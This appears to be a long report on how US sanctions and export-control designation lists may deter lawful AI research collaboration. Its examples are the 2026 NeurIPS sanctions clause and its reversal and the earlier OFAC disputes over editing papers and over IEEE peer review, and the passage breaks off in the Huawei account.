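# How Public Designation Lists Affect AI Safety Research, Publication and Open-Weight Collaboration

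## What designation lists are and how they can deter lawful research

A designation list is a published list on which an authority names organisations, projects or people as security risks or wrongdoers. Some lists carry penalties for anyone who deals with the listed parties, while others impose few legal duties and work mainly through publicity. Governments have long used such lists against terrorist groups, drug traffickers and suppliers to weapons programmes. Since 2019 the United States has also listed Chinese companies and institutes that work on artificial intelligence (AI).

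AI researchers in different countries write papers together, review one another's conference submissions, and build on open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of this stays lawful when one of the parties is on a designation list, but some of the lawful activity may stop anyway. The losses could include AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Very little of the evidence on this comes from AI safety itself. The legal rules apply to research of every kind, and some of the most careful measurements of deterrence come from studies of surveillance and abortion law, which are relevant to AI only by analogy.

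### Four kinds of US designation

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN list. The compliance guide *Program and Events FAQ* (2025) explains that a listing freezes a party's assets and that US persons generally may not deal with that party without a specific licence. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation*, notes that the regulations of several sanctions programmes count "services of any nature whatsoever" as property. Dealing can therefore include services, and it can be illegal either to provide a service to a listed person or to receive one from them.

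The Entity List, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is much narrower. It names foreign parties to whom nobody may supply items "subject to the EAR" without a licence. The EAR, or Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical know-how as well as goods. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, a committee of State, Defense and Energy officials, chaired by Commerce, approves changes to the list, and licence applications most often face a presumption of denial. A party can be listed for activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, even if it has broken no export rule. A listed party can ask for removal, but the restrictions stay in force while the committee considers the request.

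The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, identifies companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. Its direct legal effects are on defence procurement, and some listed companies have contested the label in court. A supply chain risk designation is a US finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can exclude the supplier from federal contracts. It can apply to an American company, whereas the Entity List includes no US persons.

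| Designation | Who decides | What it restricts | Co-authoring | Reviewing | Downloading a published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury (OFAC) | Nearly all dealings by US persons | May be a prohibited service without a licence | Unclear; may be a service | Arguably exempt in some programmes; unsettled |
| Entity List | Committee chaired by Commerce | Supply of items subject to the EAR | Lawful for open research without controlled inputs | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
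| 1260H list | Defense Department | Defence procurement | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Supply chain risk designation | Federal agencies, including the Pentagon | Use of the supplier in affected federal contracts | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful outside affected contracts |

According to BIS, Commerce, State and Treasury keep separate lists because their programmes have different purposes and legal foundations. The Treasury alone runs several lists with different restrictions, as Stony Brook University's *Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) Regulations* explains to its researchers. People do confuse the lists, and in 2026 a wrong link in the handbook of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, caused trouble.

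### Where published research stands

Most open research is exempt from export controls under the fundamental research exclusion. The principle dates from the Reagan administration's National Security Decision Directive 189, which kept the results of basic and applied research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", according to a 2026 law-firm overview on Mondaq. Under section 734.8 of the EAR, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, technology or software that comes out of fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Research counts as fundamental when scientists ordinarily publish and share such results broadly, and when the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

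Co-authoring a paper with someone at a listed institute is therefore usually lawful under export controls, because the Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR and the results of the joint work are not. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology or software that one partner gives the other to do the research, so an American group that shares controlled, unpublished software with a listed partner may still need a licence. The exclusion also stops applying to results that the researchers decide to withhold. It still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own confidential information before publication, or if a university briefly delays the paper to protect a patent.

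AI safety researchers sometimes withhold a working attack on a model so that nobody can misuse it. If the withheld material is technology or software within the scope of the EAR, it would not qualify for the exclusion for published material, and passing it to a listed partner could require a licence. This is an inference from the text of the rule, and the result would be odd, since researchers could face the restriction because they were cautious about publishing.

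A related rule in the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations protects material before publication, when authors send it to foreign co-authors, editors, journal reviewers or the organisers of open conferences with the intention of publishing it. According to the *Commerce Export Control Brochure*, unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested public counts as publication, and fundamental research can take place in industry as well as in universities. Downloading a listed laboratory's open-weight model raises even less difficulty, because the Entity List restricts what people supply to the listed party, and a download goes in the other direction.

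Sanctions law starts with a near-total prohibition and then makes exemptions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions programmes, denies the president power to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. OFAC has read this exemption to cover only works that already exist in complete form. Under that interpretation, it is safe to read a listed person's published paper, but helping to write or edit their next one may count as a prohibited service.

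OFAC has read the exemption for informational materials narrowly enough to require a licence for talks drawn from published papers. *OFAC guidance Iran ITSR Case No IA 2016 325474 1* gives this answer to a university that asked whether its civil engineering faculty could give such talks in Iran, which falls under a country programme. The commentary *OFAC 31 CFR 595.206* reports the same reading across programmes, including those built on lists of names. Some programmes do not have the exemption at all. The main counter-terrorism programme rests partly on the United Nations Participation Act, and Hogan Lovells point out that the exemption does not automatically apply there. The statute's examples of informational materials run from phonograph records to CD-ROMs and do not mention model weights. The examples are not exhaustive, so a finished, published model plausibly qualifies, but a lawyer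 would have to argue for that.

### The chilling effect and its routes

Lawyers call the deterrence of lawful conduct a chilling effect, and they still start from the account in Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Schauer defines an activity as chilled when fear of punishment deters people from it. He counts fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of a government benefit as punishment, and such benefits would include research grants. The fear can be rational even for someone who knows the conduct is lawful, because courts make mistakes and a defence costs money.

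Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, agrees that chilling happens but doubts Schauer's explanation, which assumes that people know the law and weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks. He cites a large body of psychological and criminological research in which people often do neither, including a review of many studies that rated the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". In his theory, people who are unsure what is safe conform to what they believe to be the norm around them. They stop speaking, and they also start doing what is approved. He predicts the largest effects where the threat is personal. According to Chen (2026), in *Book review*, the later version of the theory in Penney's 2025 book has four elements: observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power.

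Co-authorship fits this description well because it is public, and in August 2024 BIS pointed universities to software that maps who has published with whom (BIS, 2024). A listing can stop lawful work in four ways, which often occur together but need different remedies.

Designation lists can deter lawful research when people cannot tell what the rules forbid. In 2022 the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a US non-profit, asked OFAC for permission to invite three SDNs, and two other men associated with Hizballah, to speak at a conference in Beirut. OFAC refused, saying that their participation would be a prohibited service. The foundation sued, and in November 2024 OFAC told the court that the invitations needed no licence. According to Hogan Lovells, the decision depended on the facts of the case: the speakers received no payment or anything else of value, the foundation alone ran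 the event, and it gave them no training. The foundation had therefore held back for two years from conduct that OFAC later judged lawful. The case concerned political dialogue, so it provides limited reassurance for technical conferences. It also matters whether the listed person trains or assists others at the event, and a tutorial on machine learning might count as training.

BIS has acknowledged that participants in technical standards work may not know which other participants are on the Entity List. The list's reach can also change quickly. In October 2025, The Wire China reported that the Trump administration had just enlarged the list by more than 20,000 companies. The FAQs that BIS updated on 10 November state that a listing does not automatically extend to legally separate subsidiaries and affiliates. A researcher who checked a partner's status in October could have found a different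 answer six weeks later.

Designation lists can lead to over-compliance, in which a university or company refuses dealings that the law allows in order to avoid those it forbids. This caution has some basis in BIS guidance, which says that US companies may deal with a listed entity but that transactions "of any nature" with one carry a red flag and call for caution. University guidance can be stricter than the regulations. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* states that the fundamental research exclusion does not cover collaborations with listed prohibited or debarred parties, but section 734.8 of the EAR contains no such limit. The statement may be shorthand for the real restrictions on controlled inputs, or for the separate law on SDNs, but a researcher who relied on it would turn down lawful projects. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS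 Entity List* instead provides questions about whether the work will use technology subject to the EAR, whether anything will go to the listed entity or its employees, and whether the entry covers all items or only some. Working through these questions takes longer than refusing outright, but a project can still be approved.

**Stigma by association.** A researcher who is confident that a collaboration is lawful may still not want to appear beside a listed name. American courts have accepted that an official label can cause this kind of reputational harm. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, recounts *Meese v. Keene*, in which the Justice Department had labelled three foreign films "political propaganda". An exhibitor remained free to show them, but the Supreme Court let him sue because he had demonstrated that exhibiting them under that label would threaten his reputation and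 career. The court has been less receptive to people who said that the mere prospect of surveillance had silenced them. The overview on Mondaq observes that a separate Pentagon list of foreign institutions, made under section 1286 of an earlier defence act, now affects institutional reputation as well as grant eligibility.

**Retaliation by the listed side.** The listed organisation, its colleagues or its government can respond by withdrawing from joint work or by punishing those who continue it. This stretches Schauer's definition, because a scientist who pulls out in protest is not acting out of fear, and the American partner who loses a co-author has made no decision. The lawful work still stops, and a clearer explanation of US law would not bring it back, which is a good reason to count this route separately.

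### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a joint paper is worth 10 units to the people deciding whether to write it, and they would lose 1,000 units if sanctioned. They go ahead if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, which is the perceived probability of a sanction multiplied by those 1,000 units.

Suppose a joint paper is worth 10 units to a researcher and the possible penalty is 1,000. The break-even risk is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. At a perceived risk of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the work goes ahead. If the partner's institution then appears on a list and the perceived risk rises to 2%, the expected loss becomes 20 and the work stops, even though the law on the paper has not changed. When the possible penalty is so much larger than the benefit, a small change in perceived risk can decide whether the work goes ahead.

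The other routes change different parts of the calculation. If the university receives only 2 of the 10 units of benefit but would bear the whole sanction, its break-even probability is 0.2%, so it would refuse the project at 0.5%, before any listing. Stigma can deter the work even if the legal risk stays the same, because a certain loss of 6 units in reputation, added to the expected loss of 5, exceeds the paper's value of 10. Retaliation removes those 10 units of benefit. A safe harbour, a written guarantee that specified conduct will bring no penalty, lowers the perceived probability of a sanction but does not reduce a loss of reputation.

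*Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) describes the same imbalance in speech, where the speaker alone faces the penalty but captures only part of the value, because information benefits everyone who receives it. This probably applies strongly to AI safety findings. If so, authors and universities will give up some papers whose benefit to society would have justified the risk.

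Penney's objection applies here too, since few scientists calculate the risk of a penalty before emailing a co-author. A compliance office is more likely to make that calculation, though even there the perceived risk may differ greatly from the actual one. BIS received at least nine reports in ten years from universities about possibly illegal exports to Entity List parties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024). Some of those cases involved genetic material. The figure counts only what universities chose to disclose, so there may have been more violations, but it is little evidence that joint papers often lead to penalties.

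### What would count as evidence

Surveys are the cheapest way to look for a chilling effect. Penney cites a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, in which 28% of respondents said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. Surveys can also reveal projects that people never started, which leave no other trace. But the results depend on people's own accounts of their motives, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond.

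Before-and-after data record what people did. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports Penney's finding that views of privacy-sensitive material fell in both the short and the long term after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance. Such data are hard to interpret because other things changed at about the same time.

A comparison group can help identify a chilling effect, but a convincing one takes work to construct. Canes-Wrone and Dorf studied American state laws against late-term abortion over more than two decades. They looked at abortions in the month before the forbidden period, which the laws did not restrict. Without a chilling effect, these should have stayed level or risen as some women had the procedure earlier, but they fell. The decline held after accounting for the number of providers and public opinion, and it lasted beyond the year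 of enactment. It did not appear where a bill had failed, which suggests that publicity alone did not cause it. Canes-Wrone and Dorf chose abortion partly because they could find no comparable data on speech, and they call their findings "strongly suggestive" of a chilling effect.

The equivalent study of a designation list would count joint papers with listed institutions before and after the listing, and compare the change with that for similar institutions in the same country that were not listed. Travel limits, funding cuts and general US–China tension can also reduce collaboration, but the comparison removes their effects if they fall equally on both groups. They may not, because governments tend to list institutions they already distrust, and funders and visa officers may distrust them too. In that case, the study would overstate the list's effect. It would understate the effect if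 the listing scared researchers away from every Chinese partner, because joint papers with the comparison group would fall too.

Documented withdrawals fill some of this gap. When a researcher resigns from a committee and publishes the reason, the statement is good evidence of what caused the withdrawal but almost none of how common such withdrawals are. People who withdraw publicly are also unlikely to be typical, since someone who is frightened has good reason not to explain.

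Even an accurate measure of a fall in collaboration does not show whether the authority wanted it. Schauer distinguished the benign deterrence of conduct that a law is meant to stop from the chilling of protected activity. Lists blur that distinction because part of their purpose can be to make people more careful than the rules require, as BIS's red-flag advice does openly. A university that declines to send controlled equipment to a listed weapons institute is responding as the list's issuers intended. If the same university turns down a joint paper on testing published AI models for dangerous behaviour, one that would use no controlled inputs and be published in full, it gives up work that the export rules deliberately left free. Officials have never said what they want for many projects that fall between these two cases, so a count of missing papers cannot show which losses were intended.

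## How NeurIPS applied a sanctions list to paper submissions in 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious venues for AI research, is run by a Californian non-profit foundation. In March 2026 its organisers told authors that US law prevented the conference from accepting papers from sanctioned institutions. Many readers took this to cover Huawei and other large Chinese companies. Four days later the organisers apologised and said they had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. Safety researchers also publish at NeurIPS, but the reporting on this episode is about AI research in general.

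### From the handbook to the apology

The organisers released their Main Track Handbook, the rulebook for authors and reviewers, on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, reproduces the disputed clause. The organisers wrote in the clause that US law prohibited "services" to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", and they counted peer review, editing and publishing as services. They linked to the Sanctions List Search, which is run by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, and searches the SDN list together with several less restrictive lists.

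Accounts of the original wording differ. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a ban on SDNs and their affiliates, which is the wording now on the NeurIPS website. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described a broader version on 26 March, before the correction. Global Times published after the apology and may have copied the amended page. If the broader version is right, both the wording and the link were too broad, although the organisers later traced the error to the link.

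On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Global Times reported that the society also threatened to drop NeurIPS from its recommended list of conferences and journals unless the organisers restored equal rights for all institutions.

The protest spread on Thursday. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott and announced plans to take NeurIPS off its own list, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also objected. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Some researchers outside China also objected. The Transmitter's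 *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who announced that day that she would not referee any NeurIPS papers in 2026. She had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country, and called the policy absurd.

CAST followed its criticism with penalties on Friday 27 March. It stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would not count the year's NeurIPS papers as representative research outputs in its evaluations. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported this while Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC still appeared to be banned. Baptista, who covered the reversal for Reuters, wrote that the organisers apologised on X soon afterwards. The blog analysis dates CAST's penalties to Thursday, but Reuters and Global Times date them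 to Friday, within hours of the apology.

In the longer statement on its home page, NeurIPS (2026) says the link led to a government tool with "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. The organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and accept responsibility for it. They replaced the link and rewrote the text so that the ban covered only SDNs and people connected with them.

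The timing suggests that the Chinese protests at least hastened the correction, but it doesn't show that the organisers invented the miscommunication. Baptista reports that the conference's earlier restrictions had covered only the SDN list, which fits their account of a mistake. Researchers outside China were complaining too, and the organisers may have learned of the mistake from the protests and complaints.

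### Whom the wide and narrow rules exclude

Most of the confusion came from the Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list, which includes Huawei and SMIC. The blog analysis explains that this list only bars US persons from trading the companies' publicly listed securities. It does not restrict anyone from reviewing their employees' papers. The search tool returns these companies alongside SDNs, so an author who looked up Huawei would have found a match and could reasonably have concluded that its researchers were barred. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese entities in the database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

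The position of Chinese universities was less clear. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) names Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among institutions sanctioned by various US agencies. Both are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search. But the organisers had also written that they must obey US "trade restrictions", which include the Entity List. A researcher at Harbin might have found no match in the tool and still been unsure whether to submit.

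| Party | Handbook of 23 March | Rule since 27 March |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, SMIC | Apparently excluded | Eligible |
| SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk | Apparently excluded | Eligible |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Unclear | Eligible, unless affiliated with an SDN |
| SDNs | Excluded | Excluded |
| People and institutions connected with an SDN | Excluded if they represent it | Excluded if NeurIPS reasonably believes that they represent it or are affiliated with it |

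Researchers whose own employer is on the SDN list were still excluded after the correction. According to Tang, the list includes about 873 Chinese entities, but these are entities of every kind, and none of the press accounts names a university or AI laboratory that the narrow rule still excludes.

Some press coverage also got the lists wrong. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article wrongly puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC on the SDN list. If they had been on it, the correction would have made no difference to them. A Chinese author checking in late March whether a colleague at Huawei could be on a paper would have found contradictory answers from reputable sources.

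### The "affiliated with an SDN" clause

NeurIPS's current policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, is a single paragraph. The organisers refuse papers from SDNs and from anyone they reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". An employee who submits a paper under a listed institute's name presumably represents it. Affiliation is looser, and the policy does not define it. The term could cover a professor with a part-time post at a listed institute, a university department that shares a laboratory with one, or perhaps even a student on a listed company's scholarship.

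OFAC's restrictions apply to an unlisted company if SDNs own at least half of it. The NeurIPS clause has no such threshold. The organisers cut the number of lists from several to one, but the new clause may cover more people connected to each listed party. The handbook text it replaced, in the version the blog reproduces, mentioned only people "representing" sanctioned institutions.

The words "reasonably believes" make the organisers the judges of who is affiliated. There is a practical case for this, because a conference with more than 20,000 submissions cannot investigate every author's employment. But an author could lose a paper if the organisers' belief was reasonable but wrong, and the policy includes no procedure for disputing it. The organisers already collect much of the information they would need to apply the clause strictly. In the current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires every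 author to keep an up-to-date profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews, and to include even sabbaticals and one-day-a-week consulting. The stated purpose is to prevent conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that anyone has used the profiles to screen for sanctions.

The corrected text also contains mistakes. It wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, and the handbook's eligibility section now consists of a link labelled as State Department guidelines. The organisers also promise to consider papers from institutions that the State Department has categorised as "Non-SDN". That is the Treasury's label for its milder lists, so the organisers presumably meant to reassure companies such as Huawei. Someone unfamiliar with the label could think an institution needs a government classification before it can submit.

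### The legal position and the objections to it

The foundation is right that US sanctions restrict its dealings with SDNs, because it is a US organisation. The organisers add that their policy matches those of the Association for Computing Machinery and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), large professional societies that publish much of the research in computer science. On this view, they had to apply the narrow rule, and their only mistake was announcing a wider one.

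It is much less certain that peer review is legally a "service". The organisers state that it is, and that providing it to an SDN is "strictly prohibited", but according to the blog analysis no court has ruled directly on the question. There is a reasonable argument for the organisers' reading, because reviewers comment on a draft and the authors revise it in response, which resembles the help with unfinished work that OFAC has treated as a service. But OFAC gave way in 2004 over the editing of papers from embargoed countries, and in 2024 over the listed speakers in Beirut. A referee's detailed suggestions do, however, look more like assistance than an invitation to speak does.

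The organisers describe the law as more settled than it is. Their caution is understandable, because the foundation alone would face the penalty if it reviewed an SDN's paper and turned out to be wrong about the law. In 2019, the Commerce Department ended a similar dispute over the IEEE's treatment of Huawei reviewers by clarifying its rules. According to the blog analysis, OFAC issued no such clarification in 2026. The present policy therefore depends on the foundation's own reading of the law, which its lawyers could revise.

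Some critics objected mainly to the wide rule. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the rule would have been "pointless and self-destructive". The correction largely addressed his objection.

Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, made a complaint that also applies to the narrow rule. He accepts that organisers should not get into trouble for breaking the law, but thinks they should tell authors whether they have asked OFAC for an exemption or waiver. This would take little effort. A refusal would at least show authors that the government insisted on the exclusion, and a licence might end it.

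Roudi would also be happy for conferences to leave the United States, and Zador agrees. But the 2026 meeting was already planned for Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, and US law still applied because the foundation is in the United States. To avoid this, the foundation would have to move, as some researchers proposed. Even then, its American reviewers would still have their own obligations under sanctions law as US persons.

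The CCF's objection goes further than any of these, because it opposes excluding institutions on political grounds, whichever list is used. A shorter list would not satisfy it, and if peer review counts as a service, the organisers could not lawfully satisfy it without a licence. The blog analysis also objects that in 2025 the foundation's board had no publicly listed member from a mainland Chinese institution, although such institutions supply many of the papers. The organising committee, which runs each year's conference, is more mixed, and in 2026 it includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. But the committee said it was "saddened to learn" of the foundation's mistake, which suggests that its members had little say in the clause.

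### What lasted after the correction

CAST did not withdraw its penalties when the organisers apologised. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. Global Times notes that the refusal applies to CAST's own evaluations, and that the national academic societies may still judge the papers on their merits. The refusal is therefore narrower than The Star suggested in reporting that CAST "would no longer recognise" the papers. Even so, the blog analysis argues that CAST's recognition affects grants and promotion, so the same paper could help a Chinese researcher more at another conference.

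One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China he was still unsure whether to submit, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different priorities. Another, a former NeurIPS area chair (a senior volunteer who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers), said many of his peers had decided against it because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. He also said CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. Both spoke anonymously, and the former area chair was describing other people's decisions. Their accounts are good evidence of the pressure on Chinese researchers but little evidence of how many gave in to it.

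Some people also refused to review. The Wire China reports that Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the process, but doesn't say how many. The summary on Caixin Global's page mentions two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles and a professor at the University of Illinois who declined to review for the first time since 2020. That summary was wrong about the SDN list, so these cases need better confirmation. According to the blog analysis, the 2025 conference needed over 20,000 reviewers and more than 1,600 area chairs, so a few refusals would make no practical difference, but if most Chinese reviewers refused, they would be very hard to replace.

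### Exclusion by mistake and withdrawal in protest

The compliance error and the counter-boycott could both have reduced submissions to NeurIPS, but in different ways. The wide rule stood for only four days in March and the paper deadline was in May, so the organisers had no main-track submissions to reject under it. Any loss from the error came from authors who changed their plans, for instance by deciding to send joint work with Huawei elsewhere and not reversing that decision after 27 March. Some may also have lost confidence in the conference, since The Wire China found Chinese scientists worried that an international venue could exclude them with little notice.

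The counter-boycott was still in force at the deadline. It also affected many more people, because CAST's penalties apply to Chinese scientists whether or not their institutions are on any US list. A researcher at an unlisted university who stayed away in May was complying with pressure at home. American law had never forbidden her paper, and a clearer statement from OFAC in April would not have restored her travel funding. The counter-boycott therefore probably kept more Chinese papers out of the conference than the error did directly, though it would not have happened without the error.

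Tan refused to review on principle, and her refusal belongs with neither group. She welcomed the clarification but still objected that academic publishing was subject to "unilateral U.S. control".

### The missing numbers

*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) provides a baseline for measuring the sanctions list's effects. It reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). No comparable count for 2026 has been found, nor has a count of reviewers who withdrew or papers refused under the eligibility clause.

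Even the Chinese share in 2025 is uncertain. The blog analysis puts mainland institutions at roughly 12% to 15% of accepted papers, or about 630 to 790. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that tracks the AI industry, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. Those two findings are hard to reconcile unless the analysts assigned papers to countries in different ways. The Economist estimates that about half of the 2025 papers had an author with a Chinese academic background, but many of those authors now work in the United States and elsewhere.

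The total number of submissions in 2026 would not reveal much without a breakdown by country. Suppose that mainland Chinese institutions also supplied 15% of submissions in 2025, or about 3,200, and that a fifth of those authors stayed away in 2026. The conference would lose about 650 papers. But submissions grew by an average of about 2,400 a year between 2020 and 2025, from just under 9,500 to more than 21,500, so ordinary growth could offset the whole loss.

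In August, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it had received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and had accepted 102 (48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta). These totals also cannot show whether fewer proposals came from China or whether any workshop on AI safety lost its Chinese speakers. The sanctions list may have affected safety papers, but there are no data to confirm or rule this out.

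The organisers could settle much of this from records they already hold, since OpenReview has the affiliations of every author and reviewer. They could publish submissions and acceptances by country and subject area for 2025 and 2026, with safety as one of the subjects, along with the number of invited reviewers and area chairs who declined. Totals for groups of institutions would be enough and wouldn't expose individual authors to trouble at home. Separate totals for Chinese companies on the Treasury's milder list, such as Huawei, and Chinese universities on no Treasury list, such as Tsinghua, would be particularly useful. A larger fall among the companies would suggest that the March mistake had a lasting effect. If the universities fell as much or more, the boycott would be the more likely cause, because university researchers depend more on the academic assessments that CAST can influence.

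## Exemptions written after sanctions lists disrupted publishing and technical standards

Other scientific bodies restricted researchers because of US sanctions or export controls before NeurIPS did. In the early 2000s some publishers stopped editing papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from peer review, and US companies began withholding information at technical standards meetings attended by listed companies. Officials later allowed most of this work through a general licence, a clarification and a series of rules. None of these cases concerned AI safety, but the most recent rule could plausibly cover some joint safety testing.

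### The editing dispute of 2003–2004

The publishing dispute arose from country embargoes, not from a list of names. The embargoes applied to authors in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan because of where they lived, regardless of what their universities did.

Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004) recounts that the IEEE tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran, discovered that the transfer would be illegal, and started asking the Treasury about its other activities. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) replied on 30 September 2003 that Americans needed a licence to reorder an Iranian author's sentences, correct the grammar or replace inappropriate words, because this might produce a "substantively altered or enhanced product" (quoted in Suber's *More on trade embargoes*, 2003). Offenders risked fines of up to $500,000 or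 ten years in jail, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Society lifts publishing moratorium on works from embargoed countries* (2004).

The IEEE had already stopped editing papers from the embargoed countries while it waited for an answer. It still sent them out for peer review, and over about a year its journals printed some 30 Iranian papers as submitted. It also suspended most member benefits in those countries, including email addresses, access to its online database and conference discounts. Most of its roughly 1,800 members in Iran left.

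Other publishers read the same ruling differently. The American Chemical Society stopped publishing papers from the embargoed countries in November 2003, after a warning from its lawyers. It had published about 60 of the 200 papers it received from Iran that year. It resumed editing and publishing in February 2004, although the ruling still stood, because its head of publications thought the moratorium breached the society's ethical guidelines. The IEEE applied for a special licence, but most publishers carried on as before, according to *Freedom to Publish*. The ruling therefore disrupted research most where a publisher's lawyers were cautious.

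More than 5,300 IEEE members signed a petition against the institute's treatment of colleagues in embargoed countries. Representative Howard Berman, who had written the 1988 exemption for informational materials, called OFAC's interpretation "patently absurd".

OFAC partly relented on 2 April 2004, when it wrote to the IEEE that ordinary peer review was not a prohibited service (OFAC, 2004). Reviewers may point out errors, ask for more data or suggest cuts, but the author decides what to change, and reviewers do not replace the author's work with their own. OFAC also accepted copy editing as a necessary part of publication. It still prohibited Americans from working with an author in an embargoed country in a way that resulted in "co-authorship or the equivalent".

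This reasoning weakens the NeurIPS organisers' claim that peer review is a service they cannot provide to SDNs. OFAC extended its conclusion to papers from "an author with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited". But OFAC was interpreting country programmes that exempt informational materials, and some list-based programmes have no such exemption. The letter is a helpful precedent for NeurIPS, but relying on it without asking OFAC would be risky.

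Publishers had similar doubts about relying on the letter in 2004. Allan Adler of the Association of American Publishers told Physics Today that it did not protect publishers whose reviewing or editing differed from the IEEE's. Marc Brodsky, the head of the American Institute of Physics, objected to the ban on enhancing manuscripts because he liked to think that publishers did enhance them.

On 27 September 2004, two publishers' associations, the writers' organisation PEN American Center and the independent publisher Arcade sued OFAC. They argued that its rules violated the First Amendment and both of the statutes behind the embargoes, according to Physics Today's *Publishers Sue US Treasury* (2004). The Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi joined the effort a month later, and 55 publishers, most of them non-profit, helped pay for the case, according to PEN America's *PEN Co-Plaintiffs Settle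 OFAC Lawsuit*.

OFAC announced a general licence, which permits a class of activity without anyone having to apply, on 15 December, eleven weeks after the suit began. *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004) authorised "all transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to" publishing books, journals and newspapers. This covered substantive editing, payments to authors and collaboration on new work, so it ended the ban on co-authorship. The licence excluded the governments of Cuba, Iran and Sudan, but did not count universities, research institutions or their staff as government.

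The licence did not authorise software development or the export of information that needed an EAR licence. An American and an Iranian could therefore rely on it to write a paper together about a machine-learning method, but not to write the code together.

PEN America (2004) said that OFAC had acted in response to the suit, but a Treasury official told Miller (*OFAC reverses embargo ruling*) that the aim was to promote the free flow of information and let dissidents be heard. The timing favours PEN's account, although Berman's criticism may have contributed. The publishers continued their case because OFAC, by granting a licence, still claimed the power to regulate publishing. Ebadi settled first, and both her suit and the publishers' ended in 2007, according to AUPresses' *The OFAC Lawsuit*.

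The IEEE's members in Iran waited longer than its authors for an answer from OFAC. The IEEE asked about five kinds of membership activity in July 2004, and OFAC (2005) replied the following May that the new general licence covered standards development and joint work.

### Huawei's reviewers at the IEEE

The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The IEEE issued its first guidance six days later and stopped Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers. They could still submit their own work and attend conferences open to the public, according to RICentral's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The IEEE was concerned that reviewers receive unpublished technical material, since even an email or a conversation can count as an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

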